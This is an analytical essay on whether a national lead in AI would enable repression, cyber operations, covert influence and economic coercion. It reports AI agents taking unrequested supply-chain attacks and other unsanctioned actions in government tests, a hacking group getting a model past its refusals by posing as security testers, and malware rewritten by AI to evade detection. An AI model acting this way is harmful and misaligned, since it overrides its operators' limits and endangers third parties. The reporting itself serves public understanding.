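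A ruler would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human who attempted an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because he could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. This risk might deter a cautious ruler, but one who expected his officers to remove him soon might accept it.

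For now, enforcers are much harder to replace than analysts, because robots cannot yet do most police work. A near-term lead would mostly let a police force watch more people, but a ruler could still lose power if officers refused to act.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei describes four tools for seizing or keeping power. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and also follow citizens around. AI surveillance could produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could shape people's opinions over years of daily contact. AI could also advise a leader on strategy, including how best to use the other three tools.

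Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI next, then non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Democracies have rules against turning soldiers and spies on the public, but he fears that tools needing very few operators could bypass them.

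His claims about propaganda are the least well supported. He predicts that powerful AI could essentially brainwash many or most people, extrapolating from users who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while talking to chatbots. The users who become most attached may be unusually susceptible. Nazi radio mostly strengthened existing prejudices and backfired in some places, which is a reason to doubt that propaganda could convert a whole population, though a radio broadcaster could not adjust its message to each listener.

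His case against China also leads him to oppose selling chips to Chinese companies. Blocking those sales would help Anthropic by holding back its competitors, which is a reason to check his claims about China. But the argument about soldiers who refuse orders applies to any government.

Amodei argues that a balance of power among states with powerful AI might prevent world conquest but still leave each government free to oppress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. Several states could therefore use AI for severe repression without any of them having a lead over the others.

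### What surveillance has done in China

The best statistical evidence comes from China, and it concerns systems much older than today's language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local unrest leads the government to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether these purchases reduce later unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, they combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

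The study found that governments bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and that places that bought more had less unrest later. Comparing unrest before and after the purchases could mislead, because protests might have died down anyway. The study therefore used the weather, which affects how easy it is to protest but has no direct connection with police budgets. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets had a smaller effect on unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

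The records of unrest came from an automated database of news reports. If local officials who bought more cameras also censored the news more effectively, some of the apparent decline in protests would be a decline in reporting. Even a real decline is weak evidence that people became more content, since they may have become more afraid.

Police contracts also helped Chinese AI companies innovate, as MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* explains. So domestic control may help a state become stronger in AI, as well as being a way to use a lead, though it has not been enough to put China ahead.

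Xu (*To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2021) studied what governments do with better information about their citizens. A dictator who does not know who opposes him may provide schools, clinics and other benefits to keep everyone fairly satisfied. If surveillance identifies the few people likely to organise an uprising, he can arrest them and spend less on benefits for everyone else.

Xu used difference-in-differences to compare Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. Suppose arrests of activists rise from 10 to 16 in counties with a new system and from 10 to 12 in counties without one. The estimated effect is 4 extra arrests, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption would fail if officials installed the systems where they already expected trouble.

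Xu found more targeted arrests and less spending on public goods in the counties with surveillance. If this pattern holds more widely, AI would hurt even people who never think of protesting, because the government would have less reason to keep them content.

The effects of surveillance may also fade. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that constant monitoring makes Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they also watch one another. But people get used to the cameras and learn which rules they can break without consequences. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combined a survey with 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities, found that people viewed digital control less favorably when they became aware of how repressive it was. A government might respond by hiding its surveillance, but people who don't know they are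 being watched have no reason to censor themselves.

The most extreme case is Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. The police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it marked 36 types of people for attention. Avoiding the neighbours or using an unusual amount of electricity could count against someone.

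Leaked documents that an international group of journalists published later that year show that an alert could lead to internment. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The technology behind this was fairly crude. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to use simple if-then rules, and officials collected a lot of the information by going house to house. The number of detentions depended on a political decision to detain people on weak suspicion, and on a huge police force. A more accurate system could have flagged fewer innocent people, but accuracy was apparently not a priority.

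Newer AI could do some of this work with fewer people. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, described how China was introducing AI in policing, courts and prisons, and developing tools to monitor opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Language models are well suited to this monitoring, so a shortage of officials who read a language no longer protects the people who write in it. ASPI's report has more evidence of what the authorities have bought or are building than of how well the systems work.

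### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main dispute in the United States in 2026 was over whether a company can limit how the government uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes".

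Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in a public place. Until recently the government would have gained little by doing so, because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and infer each speaker's political loyalties. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that agencies can already buy personal data that Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to close this loophole.

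In February 2026 Anthropic refused Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's demand that it remove the two limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

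Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when the judge struck down its designation as a supply chain risk and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

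On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

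Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority also rejected the charge of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent.

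On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force.

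The dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. A military has ordinary reasons to dislike a contract that lets a supplier object to an operation. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If these limits resemble the ones Anthropic wanted, the disagreement may have been largely about wording and who has the final say.

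But the case does show that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can exclude the company and buy from a competitor. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one supplier's hidden loyalties cannot affect all of those systems. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that objects.

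The appeals court's reasoning also conflicts with a proposed safeguard against coups. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures, possibly through their training, so that they would not blindly follow an unlawful order. But the court accepted that a model's possible refusal can be a security risk. A system that can refuse an illegal order may also refuse a legal one by mistake, and the government has the stronger incentive to remove that ability.

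### Immigration enforcement

The Decoder notes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports migrants, already uses Palantir software to track people down. In April 2025, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS from Palantir for about $30 million to help select people for deportation and follow their cases. ICE officers also use a phone app that tries to identify people from photos of their faces.

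Enforcing immigration law is different from suppressing political opposition, and people can challenge many of ICE's actions in court. But officers who photograph someone in the street may not know whether that person is a citizen, and a system that can find migrants' addresses can also find those of protesters. As with the Dutch population register, a government could use the system for a new purpose without rebuilding it.

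ICE has not used AI to replace people either. In 2025 Congress funded about 10,000 additional officers. As in Xinjiang, software identified more people to investigate or arrest, which created more work for officers.

### Repression does not require a lead

Rulers can repress people with technology as old as punch cards. Before today's language models existed, Chinese officials were using big data to anticipate protests and stop them early, according to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*.

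By a rough calculation, a government could now use AI to read every message a billion people send for about $100,000 a day. This assumes that each person sends 50 messages a day and that each message is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which makes a trillion tokens a day. It also assumes a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which is plausible for a small open-weight model. The government would need about 8.7 million human censors to do the same work if they spent five seconds on each message and worked eight-hour shifts.

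Acting on the results is harder. Suppose 100,000 of the billion people are organising opposition, and the model correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce a list of about 10 million names, of which fewer than 1% would be correct. If a better model cut the rate of false alarms to 0.01%, the list would shrink to about 190,000 names, and nearly half would be correct. More capable AI could therefore make repression much more precise, but the government would only need access to a good enough model, whether or not a rival had a better one.

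The spread of digital repression therefore shows that many rulers will use technology against their opponents when they can. Governments without a lead in AI do this too, so it doesn't tell us what a lead would be used for. If having the best AI were the main cause of repression, the United States would be more repressive than China, Russia or Iran. Differences in political systems, and in how threatened rulers feel, explain the pattern much better. Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology fit this explanation, since they rose after unrest.

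A large lead could still matter if it let a government replace its police and soldiers with robots or drones before other countries could. Soldiers could then no longer save protesters by changing sides, as they did in Bucharest in 1989, and foreign governments would find it harder to help an opposition movement against a state with far better AI. Even then, other governments could do the same once they had similar machines.

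Domestic use will probably come early, because police already have cameras, databases and legal powers, and citizens usually have much less ability to retaliate than a foreign state does.

### Would control at home lead to war abroad?

A ruler who no longer had to worry about rebellion might be freer to fight other countries, though the evidence for this is indirect. The clearest reason is that common measures against coups also make an army worse at fighting. Rulers who fear coups often promote loyal officers over competent ones, discourage units from training together and create rival forces to watch the regular army. In a 2015 book, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam Hussein's restrictions weakened Iraq's army during its war with Iran, and how it fought better after he relaxed them. If AI could reliably detect plots, a ruler could have a competent army without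 fearing it as much.

Control at home can also help a ruler continue an unpopular war by preventing opponents from organising. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian police made roughly 20,000 detentions over anti-war protests and statements, and used facial recognition in the Moscow metro to find activists. Most of this was ordinary policing, and the government also relied on propaganda and high pay for volunteer soldiers.

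Taylor Fravel found that China often compromised over territory when it faced unrest at home. If surveillance prevented the unrest, Beijing would have less reason to compromise. AI that detected every plot could also leave a leader unrestrained, and Jessica Weeks found that such leaders were more likely to start conflicts.

Rulers who are secure at home may also have less reason to fight. Some governments start wars partly to distract people from domestic problems. Argentina's military government faced a large protest in Buenos Aires three days before it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. It had already planned the invasion, but a popular victory would have helped it at home. A government that could prevent such protests would have less need for a victory.

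Individual cases don't settle whether tight control at home makes a ruler more likely to attack other countries. Stalin attacked Finland in 1939 after his purges had removed anyone who could challenge him, though the loss of so many experienced officers badly weakened his army. North Korea's rulers control their population about as tightly as any government in the world, but they have not invaded the South since 1950. Tight control may make a war easier to start or continue, but a ruler also needs something to gain and a reasonable chance of winning.

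Geddes (2014), in *Military Rule*, finds that military strongmen, who have taken personal control from their fellow officers, lose power through invasion, insurgency or uprising more often than military regimes or civilian dictators do. This might mean that unrestrained rulers provoke more foreign enemies. But part of the pattern could arise because strongmen lose power to fewer coups, which would make other exits a larger share of the total. In Svolik's data, 5% of the leaders lost power to foreign intervention. Excluding leaders removed by insiders would raise that share to 16%, although no ruler would have been more likely to face an invasion.

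Surveillance could also cause wars by giving rulers false confidence. People who know that the government reads their messages will hide what they think, so an AI system that analyses those messages may greatly overestimate support for a war. Officials who fear the same system will hesitate to warn that the army is not ready. A ruler could then start a war believing that his soldiers and the public supported him, and learn otherwise only when the soldiers had to fight.

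## Would it rely on cyber operations and covert influence instead of war?

A government that wants to change another country's policy or leaders often tries to do it secretly. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, 64 of them covert. Only about 40% of the covert attempts succeeded, but a failed plot usually cost far less than a war. A state with a lead in AI would have the same reasons for secrecy, and AI systems are already good at hacking and persuasion.

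### Five kinds of operation

News reports often use "cyberattack" or "interference" for operations with quite different aims. The table separates five of them.

| Operation | What the attacker does | Why it appeals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copies secrets and leaves the systems running | States expect it of one another and rarely retaliate | Knowing a rival's plans does not change them |
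| Pre-positioning | Gains hidden access to infrastructure in peacetime | Creates an option for a crisis without committing anyone to use it | A rival that finds the intruder may expect an attack |
| Disruption | Shuts down a service for hours or days | Does harm without soldiers and usually without deaths | The target restores the service and closes the way in |
| Sabotage of AI projects | Damages or corrupts a rival's research and computing | Lengthens a lead without bombing a data centre | The rival can do the same in return |
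| Covert influence | Works on opinion abroad while hiding who is behind it | A government may change course without any visible foreign threat | Exposure can discredit the cause |

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion, like placing a spy inside an institution and using his position to harm it. Secrecy lowers the risk of escalation and protects the attacker's reputation. Hacking also takes few resources because the attacker does the damage with the target's own equipment. For example, it can black out a city by taking control of the grid's computers instead of sending bombers.

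Cyber operations and covert influence, like other small provocations, carry a low risk of nuclear retaliation. The legal limits on them are also weak. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) notes that states have binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons but only informal arrangements for information technologies. It adds that attacking a pipeline or a water plant once took physical force, which could signal the start of a wider war.

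A defender often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing a later attack, because someone who can read a power company's files may also be able to interfere with its equipment. This confusion is most dangerous around nuclear command systems, where spying could look like preparation for a first strike.

### How much AI helps hackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign that September. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value, while people chose the targets and approved the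 important steps. The operators got Claude to comply by claiming to work for security firms testing defences.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. If four hours of Claude's work took ten minutes of the operator's time, one person could supervise about 24 such jobs at once. But Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which made its method easy to copy.

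Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals, an activist and state-linked spies were soon running similar campaigns. A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to the hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole technology from drone makers. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did.

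Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest class of models. Spies and criminals therefore gained a lot from AI without having the best systems. But Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and it benefits commercially when they are seen as capable.

AISI's tests give a better idea of what the strongest models can do. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI reported that by May a newer version had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*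 describes the second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in factories and power plants.

The model started with access to these small, undefended networks, whereas a real intruder has to get in first. AISI also did not penalise models for triggering alerts.

AISI also cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI performance, which imply that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI considers its own cyber estimates consistent with this rate. If a lead lasts *L* months and task length doubles every *T* months, the leading state's models can handle tasks

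*2^(L/T)*

times as long as its rival's. AISI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at 4 to 7 months, which would mean tasks about two to three times as long. An advantage of this size could decide whether a model completes a difficult break-in, but the rival would have the same ability within the year.

### What cyber operations have achieved

Espionage has the best record of success. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers whom officials linked to China had copied background-check records on about 21.5 million people. China could use such records for decades to identify American spies or people it might recruit.

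The best-known case of pre-positioning is also Chinese. In February 2024 American agencies said that a state-sponsored hacking group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. China denied it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. It is not publicly known whether China would use this access, or whether the possibility has made the American government more cautious.

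Cyber sabotage has been less effective than its reputation suggests. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of the about 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them within months and kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium. The worm also spread far beyond the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010.

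Russia has tried cyber disruption in Ukraine more persistently than any state has tried it elsewhere. Its hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour a year later. In June 2017 their NotPetya malware wiped computers across Ukraine, then spread to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. None of this made Ukraine change its policy towards Russia. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, Maschmeyer summarises his study of five major Russian operations and expects cyber operations to have modest strategic value.

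In a 2019 article, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 with that of about 26,000 events in the fighting, and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides struggled even to respond to events on the battlefield. Many of the attacks were fairly simple, though, such as flooding a website with traffic, so the study is weaker evidence of what a very capable attacker could do.

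In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen examine whether cyber operations between rival states achieve their aims, and argue for restraint. For a 2018 book with Ryan Maness, they had examined 192 such operations between 2000 and 2014, about one in twenty of which produced a concession. The count includes espionage, which doesn't seek concessions, but even if only half of the operations had sought one, the success rate would be about 10%. Threats by states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, which used a stricter definition of success.

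### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains these disappointing results by a trade-off among three things an attacker wants: speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects. Intensity combines how badly it harms each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's ability to command the systems it has entered and to limit what happens next. Improving one usually makes the other two worse. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes, while one that wants to do more damage has to enter more systems, where more people might notice it.

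Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine fit this well. The power cuts took many months to prepare and did limited harm. NotPetya did enormous harm but hit companies that Russia had no reason to attack.

The more systems an attacker enters, the harder it is to stay hidden. If each system carries an independent 1% chance of discovery, an attacker in 10 systems has a 90% chance of staying hidden in all of them, but an attacker in 100 has only a 37% chance. If better malware cut the chance of discovery to 0.2% per system, the attacker could enter 500 systems with the same 37% chance. Defenders can also use AI, which would raise the chance of discovery again.

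AI may also reduce how much an attacker loses when it is discovered. Another summary of Maschmeyer's research, in Lawfare, explains that a victim who finds an intruder can cancel stolen passwords, repair the flaw, delete the malware and warn others to look for the same code. An attacker whose AI writes different tools for every target might then lose access to one victim instead of hundreds. The Russian group's self-repairing malware is an early step in this direction, although Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

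AI probably helps most with speed. In one of the criminal cases, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A government hacking unit might not match that pace, even with better software. War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours, because it inherited its organisation from a patient intelligence agency. AI will not shorten the wait for a general's or a president's approval unless the government also delegates the decision.

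AI may make cyber operations harder to control. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In simulations with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that two models took 19 unsanctioned actions in a separate AISI test, including attacks on real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm from them. If a government's AI agent attacked a hospital or a neutral country without being told to, the government might face a crisis it had not chosen.

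Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of "limited utility." Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. AI weakens the argument about urgency because it can shorten preparation that would otherwise take months. It weakens the argument about importance less, because states defend their most valuable systems best and losing control does the most harm to an attacker with a lot at stake.

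### Why hacking seldom replaces force

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that even successful hacking would achieve little by itself. States use force either to take something or to make somebody give it up. Hackers cannot occupy territory, and the damage they cause is usually repairable. If Japan's bombs at Pearl Harbor had disabled ships for only a few days or weeks, he writes, Japan would have started a war with the United States for almost no gain, unless it was ready to invade at once.

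Cyber weapons are hard to use as threats because proving that they work helps the target defend against them. If a state shows that it can shut down a rival's telephone network, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. Gartzke therefore calls cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remain almost as useful after a state tells its enemies that it has them. Deniability makes cyber operations attractive for sabotage, but it hinders coercion because a government cannot make concessions to an attacker it can't identify.

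Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks are most useful to strong states that can follow them with other action, such as military force. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States cut power in parts of Caracas during its raid on Maduro. Good Authority, a political science site, applies the argument to Stuxnet, saying that the United States and Israel could attack Natanz partly because their military power made retaliation unattractive to Iran. If Gartzke is right, the neighbours of a leading state have more to fear from its hackers than a nuclear-armed rival does.

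AI could make cyber threats more credible. If a state's models kept finding new flaws faster than its rival could repair them, the state could switch off one minor system to prove its ability and still be able to attack many others. The Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon suggests that discovering an intrusion doesn't always end the threat, since American officials could not be sure they had found every intruder. The leading state would still need to threaten enough harm to make its rival give in without provoking a war. Repeated blackouts that killed hospital patients, for example, would look much like an armed attack.

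Sabotage of a rival's AI projects may be the main exception to Gartzke's argument, because even a temporary delay can be valuable in a race. Suppose a state is six months ahead and secretly delays its rival by another six. At METR's rate, the leading state's AI would go from doing tasks about 2.7 times as long as its rival's AI could do to tasks about 7 times as long. If AI was also speeding up its own improvement, the rival might never catch up. The rival might not realise it had been sabotaged, since research projects often fail for ordinary reasons. If it did find out, it would have good reason to sabotage the leading state's data centres in return.

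A state also gives up intelligence when it uses its access to a network for sabotage. Before Britain let the Americans publish the Zimmermann telegram in 1917, it obtained a second copy in Mexico to hide how it had intercepted the first. The better a state's access to its rival's secrets, the more it loses by revealing that access. This makes constant spying much more likely than frequent sabotage to cause blackouts, at least in peacetime.

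### Isolated systems and early repairs

Alex Weisiger, in his essay for Perry World House, thinks hacking is the area where AGI would most plausibly do much better than people. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because states already protect critical systems against human hackers. One protection is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. He thinks even AGI would have no reliable way to cross one.

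Stuxnet probably crossed the air gap at Natanz on an infected memory stick. So a determined state can sometimes get into an isolated system, but it may need a person to carry something inside, and it cannot easily send new instructions afterwards. Software that finds flaws a hundred times faster does not change either limitation. Isolation also burdens the defender. A power company that disconnects its equipment has to send engineers to sites it used to monitor remotely, and an AI laboratory that isolates its computers makes its own researchers less productive. A leading state could therefore slow its rival just by making it fear an attack.

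A lead in AI also helps with defence, because a state that gets a powerful model first can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and in spring 2026 the company was restricting access to it. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that spring that Mythos gives a glimpse of a world in which whoever uses AI capabilities first has the advantage.

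A state is often vulnerable to the same software flaws it could use against a rival, because both run much of the same software. Suppose the leading state finds 90% of the flaws in a widely used program and its rival independently finds 60%. If the leading state keeps its findings secret, it can attack through 90% of the flaws but remains exposed to the rival's 60%. If it has them all repaired, the rival can use only 6% of the original flaws, and the leading state has none left to use. For each flaw, a government therefore has to choose between protecting its own country and keeping a weapon. China can partly avoid this choice by moving its agencies to Chinese software, as it has been trying to do for years, but the United States would then be freer to attack that software without weakening its own.

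Repairs also take time to reach users, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. Browsers update within days or weeks, but the computers that control power stations and water plants may run old software for years because stopping them is expensive. A country that has the best model first will therefore probably protect its banks and technology companies well before its water plants.

### Covert influence

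*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

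The models' advantage apparently came from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the experimenters made a model write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

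AI also affected behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When people were asked again to donate, about four and a half months after the first request, AI had no detectable effect on donations.

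Judging by these numbers, the main obstacle to influencing a country is probably reaching its people. To move average opinion by one point just before a vote, an AI campaign would need to have a conversation like this with about 8% of voters, or 4 million people in an electorate of 50 million. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, it would need to reach more than half of all voters. Computing power for 4 million conversations would be cheap. But the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. A foreign intelligence service would have to find millions of strangers willing to talk politics for that long, on platforms that try to remove fake accounts.

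Earlier campaigns also had trouble reaching the people they needed to persuade. In a 2023 study of Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the accounts' posts. Most of those users already leaned strongly Republican, and they found no measurable effect on opinions or voting. Dov Levin counted 117 American and Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, including secret funding and public threats. On average, the interventions raised the favoured side's vote by about 3 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Open interventions worked better than secret ones.

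Governments are already trying to use AI for covert influence, and they don't need a lead in AI to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists influence campaigns among the operations that Anthropic shut down. The persuasion experiments used commercial models from several companies, and some of those models were more than a year old.

A leading state might have a larger advantage in reach, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a government secretly controlled this choice, it could reach foreign voters through conversations they started themselves, and they would return to the same chatbot for years. But the bias would be hard to hide, because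 researchers in any country can put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. If they exposed the scheme, foreign customers could switch to a competitor. The United States would have more to lose from exposure than a state whose chatbots few foreigners use.

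## Would it press others through trade, chips and access to AI?

A state ahead in AI can also pressure others openly, by withholding something they need until they change their policy. The United States already does this more than anyone else. The New York Times (2022) reported that the United States was responsible for 42% of the sanctions in place since 1950, compared with 12% for the European Union.

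*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces much of this power to global networks, which tend to concentrate around a few hubs because people join the network that others already use. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, sent its first message in 1977. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year through it. The banks created SWIFT for efficiency, but governments could use it too.

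A state with authority over a network hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain did both with its telegraph cables in 1914.

The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States and Europe together had these in banking, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. American intelligence agencies copied huge amounts of internet traffic because so much of it passed through American companies, but Washington had no legal way to make those companies shut other countries out. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are too many sellers for one state to control.

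### Who controls the hubs of AI

AI depends on several hubs, and a country that lost access would find some much easier to replace than others. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| Hub | Who controls it | What the controlling state could learn | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | American designers, Taiwanese factories and one Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Who buys chips, but little about how they use them | Years, possibly more than a decade |
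| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Who rents computing power and sometimes what they store | Months to years |
| The most capable models | A few American companies | What users ask and which documents they submit | Days or weeks, for a model some months behind |

The clearest case of AI access changing another country's behaviour involved a reward rather than a punishment. G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American technology, so it promised to phase out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The United States thereby reduced China's presence in the Gulf.

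A company can lose access to cloud services suddenly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court and Microsoft restored the services within days, but by then the refiner had turned to an Indian company for email.

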